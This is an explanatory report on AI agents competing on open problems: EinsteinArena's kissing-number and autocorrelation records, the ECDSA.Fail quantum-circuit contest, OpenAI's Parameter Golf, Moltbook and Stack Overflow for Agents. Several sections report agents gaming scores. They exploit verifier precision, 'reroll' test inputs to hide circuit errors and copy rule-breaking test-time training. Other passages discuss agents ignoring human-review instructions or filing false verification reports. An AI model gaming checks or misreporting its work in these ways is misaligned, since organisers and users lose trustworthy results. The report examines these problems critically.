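The sphere problem concerns the *kissing number*, the largest number of spheres that fit around the central one. The number is unknown in eleven dimensions, so mathematicians compete to raise the lower bound by constructing larger arrangements. The bound stood at 582 for about 40 years. Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral researcher at Aalto University, then raised it to 592, as HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds* describes. AlphaEvolve raised it to 593 in 2025, and the task for EinsteinArena's agents was to construct an arrangement of 594 spheres.

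An arrangement either has overlaps or it does not, but a yes-or-no answer would give an agent no sign that it was getting closer. The verifier therefore adds up the overlaps:

C = Σ max(0, 2 − *d*ᵢⱼ), summed over all pairs *i* < *j*

It first moves every centre to a distance of 2 from the origin, so that each sphere, with radius 1, touches the central one. The distance between centres *i* and *j* is *d*ᵢⱼ, and the two spheres overlap if it is less than 2. If two centres are 59 degrees apart as seen from the origin, the distance between them is 2 × 2 × sin(29.5°), or about 1.970, which gives a penalty of 0.030. At 60 degrees the distance is exactly 2 and the penalty is zero. An arrangement of 594 spheres has 176,121 pairs, and it is valid only if their penalties add up to zero.

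Early progress came in tiny steps. projectforty2, a website about the agent CHRONOS, describes how CHRONOS retook the lead from a rival called AIKolmogorov. CHRONOS started from the rival's improved arrangement, tried changes on the scale of one hundred-millionth, and found 11,491 that helped, reaching a score of 0.1861. An agent named Gradient then found a different arrangement that scored about 0.156. Several agents, including CHRONOS, refined it for a long time with little improvement. Its total penalty was only about equal to that of five pairs at 59 degrees, but small changes could not remove it.

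On 8 April, alpha_omega_agents submitted an arrangement with a new geometry and a score of 0.0119, about a thirteenth of the previous best. CHRONOS, JSAgent and alpha_omega_agents all worked on refining it. The official score is hard to reduce beyond a certain point because its formula has a kink at the distance where two spheres touch, and in a good arrangement thousands of pairs are at that distance.

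KawaiiCorgi's smoother function got round this by using inner products. The inner product of two centres is what you get by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. For centres at distance 2 from the origin, it equals 4 times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is exactly 2 when the spheres touch. The agent minimised

Σ (*c*ᵢ · *c*ⱼ − 2)²

where *c*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ are the centres. Bianchi and colleagues write the sum over all pairs, but it must in practice cover only those that should touch, since most pairs are much further apart. The pair at 59 degrees has an inner product of 2.060 and so adds about 0.0036. This function has no kink. KawaiiCorgi replaced it at each step with a simpler approximation and solved that with LSQR, a standard algorithm for large least-squares problems. The overlap fell to about 10⁻⁵⁰, from 10⁻¹⁰ according to the paper or 10⁻¹³ according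 to Together AI's announcement.

By then the verifier was not precise enough. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so if two centres are too close by 10⁻²⁰, the computer records their distance as exactly 2 and the penalty as zero. An agent could have claimed the record with an invalid arrangement. The organisers switched to 80 digits overnight, after which even an overlap of 10⁻⁵⁰ counted. KawaiiCorgi removed that overlap by rounding to whole numbers. The verifier, which now uses exact arithmetic for whole-number submissions, could then confirm the arrangement of 594 spheres exactly.

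### From 594 to 604

The same rounding technique soon produced arrangements of up to 600 spheres. An agent compared them and found that they all shared the same 496 centres. Of these, 16 have a single non-zero coordinate, which is 2 or −2. The other 480 have four non-zero coordinates, each 1 or −1. Two spheres overlap when the inner product of their centres exceeds 2. This can happen if two of the 480 centres have non-zero coordinates in three of the same positions, because their inner product can then reach 3. The 480 centres avoid this by using 30 sets of four positions, any two of which have at most two positions in common, so the inner product of centres from different sets cannot exceed 2. Each set allows 16 combinations of signs, which gives the 480 centres.

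To get past 600, the agent stopped using whole-number coordinates for the remaining spheres. It added 108 centres that involve √2 and a rotated set of axes in the last three dimensions. The rotation makes them fit. For an added centre and a core centre that uses one of the last three dimensions, the inner product is at most 1 + √2 × ⅔, or about 1.94. Without the rotation it could reach 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and the spheres would overlap. The total is 496 + 108 = 604, and a patient reader can check the whole construction on paper.

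It is less clear who was responsible for this stage. Bianchi and colleagues credit 594 to collaboration among agents on the platform, but write that "we had agents build on their result" to reach 604. This wording suggests that the organisers directed the second stage themselves. They name the people behind alpha_omega_agents, JSAgent and ClaudeExplorer, but not whoever ran KawaiiCorgi or the agent that found the 604 construction. Together AI's announcement says only that "the agents" had constructed it by 11 April.

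Open competition accounts for one of the eleven spheres added to the record. The other ten came from follow-up work that started from the arena's result but may not have involved rivals. The paper's abstract nevertheless attributes the whole advance from 593 to 604 to public submissions, discussion and borrowing.

### A second problem, and a person's idea

The second autocorrelation inequality involves a function *f* that is never negative. Sliding a reversed copy of *f* across the original and measuring the overlap at each position gives a new function, *g*. The score is

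∫*g*² / (∫*g* × max *g*)

The score can never be more than 1, and it gets closer to 1 as *g* becomes flatter. For example, if *f* is a box of width 1 and height 1, *g* is a triangle with area 1 and peak 1. The integral of the square of *g* is ⅔, so the score is ⅔. Agents look for better shapes by submitting *f* as a long list of step heights.

AlphaEvolve had reached 0.9610 with 50,000 steps. An agent run by Together AI improved on this by doubling the number of steps, and several others refined the result until JSAgent reached 0.962214. ClaudeExplorer then used 400,000 steps to reach 0.962643. Together AI's April announcement counted 18 solutions from 17 agents. JSAgent took the lead while the company was writing that announcement.

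Much of this progress relied on Dinkelbach's method, a way of maximising a fraction. Suppose the current score is λ. Instead of working on the fraction directly, the agent looks for a function that makes

numerator − λ × denominator

as large as possible. For the current function this is zero, so any function that makes it positive has a better score. The agent then updates λ and repeats the process.

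Bianchi and colleagues write that the method "emerged" as several agents reported success with it. Justin Kang, the student who operated ClaudeExplorer, says in *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems* that he thought of applying it himself, after progress had stalled. His agents ran experiments around the clock, compared the results with the best solution and decided what to try next. Combined with two other techniques, his idea put ClaudeExplorer in first place with 0.96199. He concludes that agents are excellent at carrying out a well-defined plan, and that people can still contribute by reformulating the problem or deciding when to abandon an approach.

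Kang also published his solutions and code, with a document explaining what had and had not worked. In his experience, a fresh agent with this document did better than one that had been running for a long time, because it did not return to dead ends. He gives no measurements. He wanted to let any new agent or person continue the work and to keep a public record of attempts and failures. His competitors could read the document too, so it could help them as well as his own agents, at no extra effort.

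His account is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of discovery by "autonomous agents in the wild". But he is only one operator, and others may have intervened less. EinsteinArena does not ask operators what they contributed, so readers cannot tell from the leaderboard how many of its other results depended on a person's idea.

### What the agents discussed

On the kissing-number board, the largest share of posts, 34 per cent, was about finding structure in the arrangements, such as symmetries, repeated distances and coordinates close to whole numbers. In other posts, agents announced new scores, summarised progress, suggested small refinements, or asked whether an older approach was worth another try. In one exchange, alpha_omega_agents and CHRONOS discussed how to improve the geometry of the best solution so far.

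The attention to structure fits the outcome, since hidden whole numbers were the key to 594. But the figure depends on a fairly crude method. Bianchi and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.5 read the posts and suggest categories, which they merged into a fixed list. A program then assigned posts to categories by searching for keywords. If a post matched several categories, the program used the one with the highest preset priority, so a different order could have given a different percentage. The method also doesn't measure whether anybody used the advice. A post that mentions symmetry counts as a discussion of structure even if it is wrong or nobody reads it.

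### Did the gains come from interaction?

Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the largest gains came from interaction between agents rather than from one unusually strong run. The step to 594 partly supports this. KawaiiCorgi's final arrangement had the same 17,088 pairs of touching spheres as the one alpha_omega_agents had published, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. alpha_omega_agents supplied the geometry, and KawaiiCorgi removed the remaining overlap.

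However, the drop from 0.156 to 0.0119 came from a single agent that had left the old arrangement behind, and Together AI's announcement also credits the breakthrough construction to one agent. This resembles the pattern in the MATLAB contests, where an occasional leap gave everybody else something to tweak. Whether alpha_omega_agents could have finished the job alone is another matter. It kept submitting improvements, and it might have found a method like KawaiiCorgi's with more time. Zou's claim that no agent could have reached the result alone still has no comparison with isolated agents behind it. (Researchers have made such comparisons elsewhere, as a later section describes.)

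The Erdős minimum overlap problem, another of the arena's tasks, fits the claim poorly. Agents try to find a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of its complement. By mid-April, more than ten agents had submitted 22 solutions and opened 37 discussion threads, where they shared partial results and helped each other debug code. None of these solutions beat the one Together AI's internal agents already had.

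The paper's family trees of solutions are also weaker evidence than they look, because the platform did not record who built on whom. Bianchi and colleagues inferred it from similarity. They described each kissing-number submission with 140 numbers, such as how often particular angles occur, and measured the distance *d* between each pair of descriptions. They then calculated

similarity = e^(−*d*/*m*)

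where *m* is the median distance between submissions. The "parent" of a submission was the most similar earlier one, provided that the similarity was at least 0.48 for another agent's work or 0.42 for the agent's own. The first threshold means that two submissions by different agents had to be less than about 73 per cent of the median distance apart. The authors chose it by hand.

Under this method, two agents that find the same geometry independently will look like parent and child, while an agent that applies a technique learned from a rival's post to a different arrangement will appear to have started from scratch. Because each submission has only one parent, the trees also cannot show an agent combining ideas from two others.

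Most failed attempts went unrecorded, so the records cannot show how much computing a result took or how many agents copied a promising solution and made no progress.

### How many records, and how solid

Together AI's announcement in April listed 11 new records, and the paper from May lists 12. The paper drops two of the earlier problems, one about packing hexagons and one about placing points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible, and adds three others, including the Erdős problem. Some entries need qualifying.

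| Problem | Earlier best, as given in the paper | Arena's best, May 2026 | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 604 | The organisers seem to have directed the work after 594 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380876 | 0.380871 | Together AI's own agents found it, and another system has since beaten it |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9626 | Another system had already claimed 0.96258 |
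| Distance ratio for 16 points (lower) | 12.889266 | 12.889230 | Together AI had listed the same value on an earlier results page |
| Prime number theorem (higher) | 0.92129 | 0.99490 | People already had substantially better solutions |
| 26 circles in a square (higher) | 2.635983085 | 2.635983095 | The gain is in the eighth decimal place |

Together AI's *EinsteinArena state-of-the-art results* (2026) includes the earlier claim on the second autocorrelation inequality, a score of 0.96258 reported by a system called ImprovEvolve. ImprovEvolve's solution had not been released, so the company compared its own result with the best public one. This is reasonable, since nobody can check an unpublished solution, but it makes the arena's improvement look like 0.0016, when the gain over the best reported score was about 0.00006. Kang reports a slightly higher score of his own, 0.96272, with 1.6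 million steps.

The distance-ratio record had also appeared, with the same digits, in Together AI's *open-problem-bounds*, an earlier version of that page. Like the Erdős record, it seems to have come from the company's own agents, so it is little evidence of what rivals can achieve by sharing. The prime number theorem is an exception for a different reason: the paper's abstract describes all 12 results as better than any previous human or AI solution, but its section on choosing problems gives this theorem as an example where people had done much better than AI.

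Bianchi and colleagues note that SimpleTES, another AI system, has since beaten the Erdős record, reaching 0.380868. The kissing-number record seems to have lasted longer. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026), a mathematics paper from September, still credits EinsteinArena with 604 in eleven dimensions. As of May, agents had not improved on the earlier best results for three of the 15 problems.

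The checks behind these records also vary in strength. The 604 construction is exact. For the prime number theorem problem, a solution must satisfy a condition over a long range of numbers, but the verifier tests only ten million random points, so it could miss a rare violation. Bianchi and colleagues say they had to keep strengthening their verifiers against invalid solutions, numerical instability and overflow, where a number becomes too large for the computer to represent. Agents will tend to find such weaknesses because they search hard for anything that improves the score.

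### Chasing the score

Bianchi and colleagues also worry that a public leaderboard may encourage agents to chase quick improvements and neglect directions that take longer to produce results. The contest between CHRONOS and AIKolmogorov looks like an example. CHRONOS made thousands of tiny changes to a rival's arrangement to regain first place, and other agents soon found better geometries. The effort had some value, because CHRONOS also published what it had learned about making very small changes, and according to its website, competitors adopted the technique. The platform has no record of how agents divided their time, so nobody can say whether the same effort would have produced a new geometry sooner.

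A larger minimum margin would discourage this kind of polishing, but it could also have excluded the refinement that led to 594. KawaiiCorgi's last step changed the score by only about 10⁻⁵⁰, yet it turned an invalid arrangement into a new record.

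## Public coding competitions joined by people and agents

On EinsteinArena, Bianchi and colleagues had to infer who had built on whom. In ECDSA.Fail, the competition run by Eigen Labs, a solution is source code in a public repository, so anyone can see which lines an accepted submission changed. Long and colleagues checked 400 of these changes against the code to find out what each did.

Participants were trying to shrink a quantum circuit that adds two points on secp256k1, the elliptic curve that secures Bitcoin and Ethereum transactions. Shor's algorithm, which can recover private keys on a quantum computer, repeats this addition many times, so a smaller circuit reduces the resources needed for the whole attack. The score is *Q* × *T*, where *Q* is the largest number of qubits (quantum bits) in use at any moment and *T* is the average number of Toffoli gates that run. These gates take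 a lot of resources on an error-corrected machine. Lower scores are better. The starting circuit used 2,715 qubits and 3,960,753 Toffoli gates, for a score of about 10.75 billion.

### From a local test to shared code

A participant, or an agent working for one, picks a public circuit to start from and edits its code. A command-line tool then tests the circuit on 9,024 inputs, using an evaluator that participants cannot change. The circuit must give the correct sum every time. It must also return all its scratch qubits to zero, because leftover values would stay entangled with the result, and it must leave no unwanted phase. Phase is a property of quantum states that a check of the output would miss, but an unwanted phase would spoil the later steps of Shor's algorithm.

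Agents usually tried a change on small cases before running the full test. They then rebuilt the promising candidates from a clean copy and compared them with the live leaderboard, since someone else might have improved on the best result in the meantime. When a submission passes and improves the score, the platform promotes it. The public record then shows its score, source code, the participant's name and the AI model the participant declared. Other participants can start from the new circuit or take a single technique from it. These rules disclose more than EinsteinArena's, because the code shows how a circuit works, though not how anyone found it.

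By 26 July the platform had received 826 submissions. It accepted 412 and rejected 253, and the other 161 failed. This acceptance rate of one half is not directly comparable with the one in 35 of Karpathy's two-day run, because participants could test at home and submit only what had already passed.

### The score after eight weeks

More than 100 participants brought the best score down from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion by 26 July, a reduction of 86.1 per cent. A later submission reached 1.259 billion. Long and colleagues ended their data with the first promoted circuit to score less than half of the 2.993 billion that Google Quantum AI had reported for its own circuit, so the cutoff date depended on the results.

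Google has not released that circuit, and it is not directly comparable with the competition's, which adds only a point known in advance. Long and colleagues therefore adapted the 26 July circuit to add a point selected by quantum data, as Google's can and as Shor's algorithm requires in its most efficient form. The adapted version needs 1,162 qubits and 1,684,161 Toffoli gates, for a score of about 1.96 billion. That is still about a third below Google's figure, although the two teams count resources somewhat differently.

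Participants first packed the starting circuit more tightly, which reduced it to about 2,000 qubits. They then replaced its method of modular division, the most resource-intensive part of the addition, and reached 1,168. A redesign of the new method produced the July circuit, which uses 1,151 qubits. The score often stalled between these steps, and several of the advances that ended a stall came from a different participant than the previous improvement. Some came from people who had just joined.

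### Trimming, new methods and recombination

Most accepted changes were small. Long and colleagues gave each of the 400 commits (recorded changes to the code) accepted by 18 July a single label for its main change:

| Main change | Commits |
|---|---|
| Removing operations or bits judged unnecessary | 244 |
| Reusing qubits or freeing them sooner | 50 |
| Clearing temporary values by measuring them | 22 |
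| Skipping work when a value is known in advance | 19 |
| Merging, simplifying, regrouping or re-encoding steps | 41 |
| Replacing an algorithm | 2 |
| Only searching for favourable test inputs | 19 |
| No material change | 3 |

In the largest group, 149 commits narrowed a comparison or another arithmetic operation to fewer bits, and 37 adjusted a threshold or the number of iterations. As in the MATLAB contests, tweaks far outnumbered leaps, and some of the rarest changes coincided with the largest drops in the score. Long and colleagues did not add up how much each type of change contributed, although Miu and colleagues did so for MATLAB.

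The table is a poor measure of novelty. It has no category for recombination, and a commit that combined three techniques received only one label. Most of the techniques had also appeared in development work before the public competition began. The histories of the biggest advances are more informative, and several of those advances started from research published elsewhere.

The new division method is one example. Dividing modulo a prime requires Euclid's algorithm, which reduces a pair of numbers step by step. Tanuj Khattar and colleagues had introduced a way to run the algorithm once, store only the decisions made at each step, and replay those decisions on the numbers the circuit needs to divide. Schrottenloher adapted this method to elliptic curves in a paper from early June, and participants submitted circuits that used it only after that paper appeared. Agents implemented and refined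 it quickly, but there is no record of an agent applying the earlier work to elliptic curves on its own. This is weak evidence about what agents can do, since Schrottenloher's paper came out only days after the competition opened, when few people had joined and their tools for searching the literature were still crude.

Agents played a larger part in the recombination behind the circuit that reached 1.259 billion. Euclid's algorithm normally requires knowing which of its two numbers is larger. On a quantum computer this takes a lot of computation, because the circuit has to compare hundreds of bits, perhaps swap the numbers, and then clear its temporary values. The new *ping-pong* method updates the two numbers in turn and checks only their last two bits. If both numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 4, it replaces the one being updated with half their sum. Otherwise it subtracts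 the other number from the one being updated and halves the result.

For example, 13 and 5 both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so 5 becomes (5 + 13)/2 = 9. Next, 13 becomes (13 + 9)/2 = 11. Now 9 and 11 leave different remainders, so 9 becomes (9 − 11)/2 = −1. After seven rounds the pair is 1 and −1, and the list of additions and subtractions is enough to divide by 5 modulo 13.

A participant working with agents combined two techniques that were already old by then: choosing between addition and subtraction based on the last bits, and replaying stored decisions. Compared with the circuit they started from, the new one used more qubits, up from 1,150 to 1,321, but the number of Toffoli gates fell from 1,284,776 to 952,707, and the score fell by almost 15 per cent.

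### How techniques travelled between teams

Some participants assigned agents to watch the leaderboard. When a new circuit appeared, an agent compared its code with the previous version, worked out which change had produced the gain, and judged whether that change would help in a different circuit. It had to read the code because commit titles were often incomplete or misleading. The agent then wrote up anything useful in research notes. Teams also added new techniques to their *skills*, which are written procedures that an agent can use for a recurring job such as reducing the number of qubits. There was further discussion on Slack and Telegram.

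Participants also shared failures by writing down what they had tried, how it had failed and what they had assumed, so that a later agent could return to the idea if the circuit had changed. One participant reported training a smaller model on correct partial circuits that the evaluator had helped to produce. The model's performance levelled off, and neither making it larger nor adding reinforcement learning helped.

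Long and colleagues describe these habits from participants' scripts, logs and discussions. They do not count how many teams used a watcher or how often a borrowed technique worked. They say that keeping separate branches stopped the search from narrowing to one design. This is plausible but untested, since nobody ran the competition without separate branches.

The organisers also encouraged different designs by adding a track for the fewest qubits, regardless of the number of gates. Its best circuit at the cutoff used 825 qubits but about 489 million Toffoli gates. On the main leaderboard it would score roughly 404 billion, nearly 40 times worse than the circuit everyone started with, so that leaderboard alone would have given nobody a reason to build it.

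### Searching for lucky test inputs

The rules do not require a circuit to be correct on every possible input. Google's and Schrottenloher's circuits also make rare errors, because tolerating a few saves gates. But if the evaluator tested every submission on the same public inputs, participants could tune their circuits to them. The evaluator therefore generates 9,024 test cases from each circuit's own code, using a standard scrambling function, so nobody can know the cases until the circuit is final.

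This defence created another weakness. Any change to the circuit, even one that doesn't affect the calculation, produces a new set of test inputs, and participants can run the evaluator themselves. The circuits even include a place for such changes in their last 96 operations, which encode a 48-bit number. For each bit, the circuit flips one of two qubits, chosen by the bit's value, and immediately flips it back. Changing the number leaves the calculation the same but changes the test inputs. Trying new numbers until the test is favourable is called *rerolling*.

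A reroll can hide errors. If a circuit fails on a fraction ε of all inputs, the chance that a random test contains no failures is about

(1 − ε)^9024

For a circuit that makes an error on one in 10,000 inputs, this chance is about 41 per cent. At one error in 1,000 it is about one in 8,300, which a long search can overcome. At one in 100 it is less than one in 2^130, too small for any search to overcome. Rerolling can also lower the score of a circuit that makes no errors, because *T* is an average over the test inputs and some inputs happen to trigger fewer gates.

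Long and colleagues found that 19 of the 400 accepted commits (under 5 per cent) were only rerolls, but about half of the commits they audited included a reroll alongside a real change. Searching for favourable inputs was evidently a normal part of the work. Some teams wrote skills for it, and it is a step in the general procedure that Long and colleagues distil from participants' methods.

The overall improvement is still real. Long and colleagues retested 42 of the accepted circuits on the same 50,000 random inputs and divided each score by the circuit's success rate. Because the success rates were close to 1, the adjusted scores fell almost as steeply as the official ones. Small errors matter more in a full attack, which chains about 28 additions. In a rough estimate that accumulates errors across those additions, some of the apparent gains shrink and others become losses.

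The adapted version of the 26 July circuit gave the right answer on 99.809 per cent of 100,000 random inputs, and the original appears to be about as accurate. By the formula above, a circuit with that error rate would pass only about one test in 30 million. Getting the original circuit to pass probably took a lot of searching.

In a companion study, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) repaired some of the known failures. The repaired circuit made no detected errors on 100,000 fresh inputs. It uses 1,419 qubits and 1.356 million Toffoli gates, for a score of about 1.92 billion. Only part of the increase from 1.259 billion is due to better accuracy, because the repaired circuit can also add a point selected by quantum data.

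EinsteinArena's sphere verifier was made exact, but a test on a sample of inputs cannot be. Competition organisers could still remove most of the reward for rerolling by drawing the final inputs themselves after a submission arrives. They could also limit how many times each participant may submit the same circuit.

### Private attempts and human choices

Participants did much of their work in private. One team explains on the project page *secp256k1 Point-Addition Challenge with Lumbda Attack* that it searches in its own programming language and translates only the finished, validated circuit into the language the competition accepts, so rivals could study the circuit but not how the team found it. The public record also leaves out local experiments, abandoned branches and private sessions with agents, so nobody can determine how many attempts an improvement took or whether one AI model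 was more productive than another.

People made many of the important choices. They decided whether to pursue fewer qubits or fewer gates, noticed when a search had stalled, and judged whether a better score reflected a better circuit. Some told their agents to rebuild a whole component and accept worse scores until the new design worked. Karpathy's loop would have discarded such a design. Long and colleagues conclude that people and agents complemented each other, but they had no comparison group of people working without agents. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their record how much the agents added.

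The four organisers also had a stake in the outcome. They are among the paper's authors, as are many of the participants, and one organiser, Gajesh Naik, is also listed among the people behind the key techniques. The organisers' openness about rerolls is somewhat reassuring, as is the fact that Craig Gidney and Tanuj Khattar of Google Quantum AI, who worked on the estimate that the competition set out to beat, reviewed drafts of the paper.

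### Parameter Golf: public code before a ruling

Invalid methods spread through public code in a larger competition that OpenAI ran in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes the task, which was to train the best possible small language model in ten minutes on eight H100 graphics processors, keeping the model and its training code within a combined 16 megabytes. As in Karpathy's autoresearch, the score measured how well the model predicted held-back text, here in bits per byte (lower is better). Over eight weeks, more than 1,000 participants made more than 2,000 submissions, and the vast majority of them mentioned using coding agents.

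OpenAI's simple starting model scored 1.22. Runpod, which sponsored the computing, reports that participants reached 1.1228 within five days and that the winner finished at 1.0565. About 60 per cent of the improvement came in those first five days.

Participants in Parameter Golf submitted their work as pull requests, which are public proposals to add code to a project on GitHub. Rivals could read and copy the code immediately. According to a copy of the contest rules, *record submissions*, OpenAI did not automatically verify every submission but would check the top entries over time. An agent could therefore build on a rival's method before anybody had decided whether it was allowed. In ECDSA.Fail, by contrast, a circuit has to pass the evaluator before it becomes part of the shared code.

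Open code made it easy to combine other people's ideas. OpenAI singles out a submission by the participant notapplica, who merged improvements from two, and probably three, earlier entries, then made further changes so that a deeper model would work. Another participant, dexhunter, extended a rival's method of compressing the model. Many other submissions were small changes to the leading entries. OpenAI thinks such changes were often useful, because strong ideas spread quickly and others refined them, but it also complains of noise.

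When a submission that broke the rules scored unusually well, other agents sometimes also copied its idea and developed it further. OpenAI does not count these cases or describe one in detail, but a participant's unofficial dashboard gives some idea of what they involved. In *Parameter Golf*, Maine notes that the submissions the organisers had flagged and closed often used illegal *test-time training*, in which a model keeps learning while it is being tested.

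Some test-time training was allowed. OpenAI praises one entry that scored each piece of text before learning from it. A model that learns from a passage before being scored on it has already seen the answers. The valid and invalid versions may differ only in the order of a few steps. Because the invalid one will tend to score better, an agent that picks its starting point by score will tend to choose it.

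In *Return to the Competition*, Maio describes following the leaderboard as a participant with little money. He had stopped competing but spent a week reading every new pull request. When he received free computing time on 2 April, he and his agents did two hours of research and settled on what he calls the big breakthrough, a method that adjusts a small add-on to the model during the test. By then, he writes, other competitors had reached 0.93. Those results cannot have stood as valid records, whichever technique produced them, because the winning score a month later was 1.0565. For a time, participants who studied the best public scores were learning from entries that would not count.

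OpenAI's staff could not read every submission, especially when several hundred arrived in a day, so they built a bot based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to screen new submissions and flag them for human review. They also reproduced each entry on the record leaderboard themselves. Under the contest's FAQ, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, participants were to raise any challenge on the pull request itself, where anyone who came to copy the code could also read the objection. Some participants built tools that helped newcomers check their entries against the rules, and notapplica and an agent ran a bulletin that explained the leading approaches. When others are copying an invalid method, the delay before a ruling matters as much as the ruling itself, but OpenAI doesn't report how long a typical invalid entry stayed up or how many the bot caught.

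Like the organisers of ECDSA.Fail, OpenAI gave unusual approaches a separate place. A second track accepted entries that weren't meant to set a record, and OpenAI judged them more on technical interest than on performance. Half of the entries on that track's leaderboard still beat the starting model, and the best reached 1.12, about what participants seeking the record had achieved after five days. OpenAI thinks agents were especially helpful here because they made it easy to try ideas that might once have seemed too slow or uncertain for a short contest.

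## Questions and answers between agents

Participants in Parameter Golf could copy a rival's whole training method from public code. Agents also need smaller pieces of help, such as a warning that a software library has changed how it reports errors. There is usually no verifier to score this kind of advice, so an agent has to try it or rely on reports from others who have. Several platforms have tried to organise this exchange since January 2026, but they differ in who should check the advice and what the checkers should gain.

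### Moltbook: many posts, few conversations

Moltbook was the first large test of whether agents would answer each other. It works like Reddit. Agents post in topical communities, comment on each other's posts and vote them up or down, while people are only supposed to read.

In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from roughly the first 40 days. Posts received about five comments each on average, but few comments led to an exchange. Reciprocity, which measures how often agents return each other's attention, was 3.3 per cent, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. In 64.6 per cent of cases, a comment had no argumentative connection to the post it answered. This measure may miss some useful comments, such as requests for more detail, that don't argue for or against anything.

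Smaller studies from the first two weeks reached similar conclusions. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) review six of them in *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*. One found that most comments never received a reply, and that the replies that came arrived within seconds. Discussions on Reddit went much deeper and lasted longer. Weidener and colleagues warn that at least two of the six studies used the same archive of posts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) adds that short chains of contact connected the agents, as they connect people on human networks. The author still suspects that the agents' activity was either a superficial imitation of a forum or a form of social behaviour quite unlike human conversation.

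Votes were a poor guide to quality. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the top tenth of posts collected 96.64 per cent of all upvotes. Some of the most upvoted posts were cryptocurrency promotions and manifestos against humanity. Votes did seem to affect behaviour, though. *MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 agents over a month, found that agents posted more after one of their posts did well, and that their later posts drifted from their declared personality. The agents also converged on the habits of each community. Rewarding posts is therefore likely to produce more posts like them.

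It is hard to say whether the agents or their owners were responding. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that the platform had weak or no checks on whether an agent or a person was behind an account. Security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, or about 88 agents per owner. One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. An apparent community may be one operator's agents talking to each other, as Weidener and colleagues point out.

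None of this shows how many posts a human dictated, which is the question *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examines. The platform's scheduler was meant to bring each agent back about every four hours, but one early study found no reliable four-hour rhythm in the posts. This could be because people prompted their agents at odd times or because agents ignored the schedule.

Agents on Moltbook also had no reason to need an answer. On EinsteinArena's boards, where agents worked on the same mathematical problem, they helped each other debug code. The silence on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about what happens when an agent needs help fixing a bug.

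### How Stack Overflow for Agents works

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site that programmers have used for more than fifteen years, has announced a version for coding agents. The announcement gives the example of an agent in San Francisco that spends 20 minutes on a problem an agent in London solved five minutes earlier. The London agent's knowledge disappeared when its session ended, and the new service is meant to preserve such knowledge.

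An agent that is planning a task or is stuck searches the service first. If it finds a post that fits, it applies the advice. If it finds nothing and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post. Under the service's skill file, a page of instructions that the operator gives the agent, it should show the draft to its human before publishing. Agents that later try the advice report whether it worked as written, worked with changes or did not work, and under what conditions. These reports are collected with the post, along with votes and replies. The service does not pick one official answer, so later readers can compare what others have tried.

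There are three types of post. A *question* describes an unsolved problem, including what the agent has tried and where it is stuck. A *TIL*, short for "today I learned", describes a solved problem, covering what broke, what the agent tried, what worked and why. A *blueprint* describes a reusable design for a kind of system, including its trade-offs and when it fails. Stack Overflow holds blueprints to the highest standard because one bad blueprint could mislead every agent that builds that kind of system.

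It is unclear how firmly the service enforces human review. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* describes the owner's approval as a requirement for publication, and Stack Overflow's announcement says humans approve what agents publish. But the only mechanism the announcement describes is the instruction in the skill file, which agents may not follow reliably. On Moltbook, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents ignored soft guidance such as "stay on topic" until it became an explicit step in the checklist they executed. Even an owner who sees the draft may approve it without knowing whether the fix is right.

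Every agent needs an owner with a Stack Overflow account. In Techstrong TV's *Verified Knowledge for AI Coding Agents*, Alex Lato, Stack Overflow's vice-president of product, explains that whatever an agent posts, votes on or verifies counts towards its owner's reputation. She contrasts this with Moltbook, where accounts could be anonymous. But one person can own several agents, and Lato has a dozen on the service.

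### Reputation for checking other agents' posts

Stack Overflow awards reputation on the new site for verifying what others wrote, rather than for writing good answers as on the original site. The company reasons that a language model can produce a plausible answer with very little effort, while checking whether it works in a real system still takes a lot of work. *MoltNet*'s findings suggest that rewarding posts could flood the service with them.

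The rule should bring in more reports, but it doesn't ensure that they are honest or careful. An agent could collect reputation by reporting "worked as written" on posts it never tried. The safest choice would be a popular post with many confirmations, where one more would look normal and add the least information. Stack Overflow did not explain in its announcement how much reputation a report earns, whether a mistaken report loses any, or whether reports from a dozen agents with the same owner count separately. Giving the reward on filing would encourage careless reports, which would be risky if the reward depended on later evidence.

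The rule also leaves authors with little to gain. By the time an agent can write a useful TIL, it has solved its problem, and the post mainly saves time for other people's agents. The agent's owner may benefit later, since the agent's next session will start without the knowledge and can look it up in the post. Otherwise the service relies on the skill file to make agents contribute, and on owners to let them.

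Agents have less to lose by sharing here than in an arena, because the reader of a debugging note usually isn't competing with its author for first place on a leaderboard. Companies may still hesitate. Peter Wilson of Mozilla.ai, who designed a similar service, asks why commercial operators would contribute to a commons that helps their competitors. He answers in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons* (2026) that companies already build on shared software such as Linux and compete on what they add to it, but he concedes that knowledge from day-to-day operations may be different.

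### How a wrong fix collects good reports

Suppose a library update makes one file upload in five fail because the library sometimes reuses a connection the server has already closed. An agent hits the error, raises the time limit for uploads from 5 seconds to 30, and tries again. The upload succeeds. The agent publishes a TIL that recommends the longer limit. Its owner sees a sensible explanation and a working program, and approves the TIL.

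The longer limit does nothing. Three agents from three different owners find the post, make the change and upload one file each. Each upload has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding with or without the change. The chance that all three succeed is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, and the chance that at least two do is about 90 per cent, so most of the agents will probably report in good faith that the change worked.

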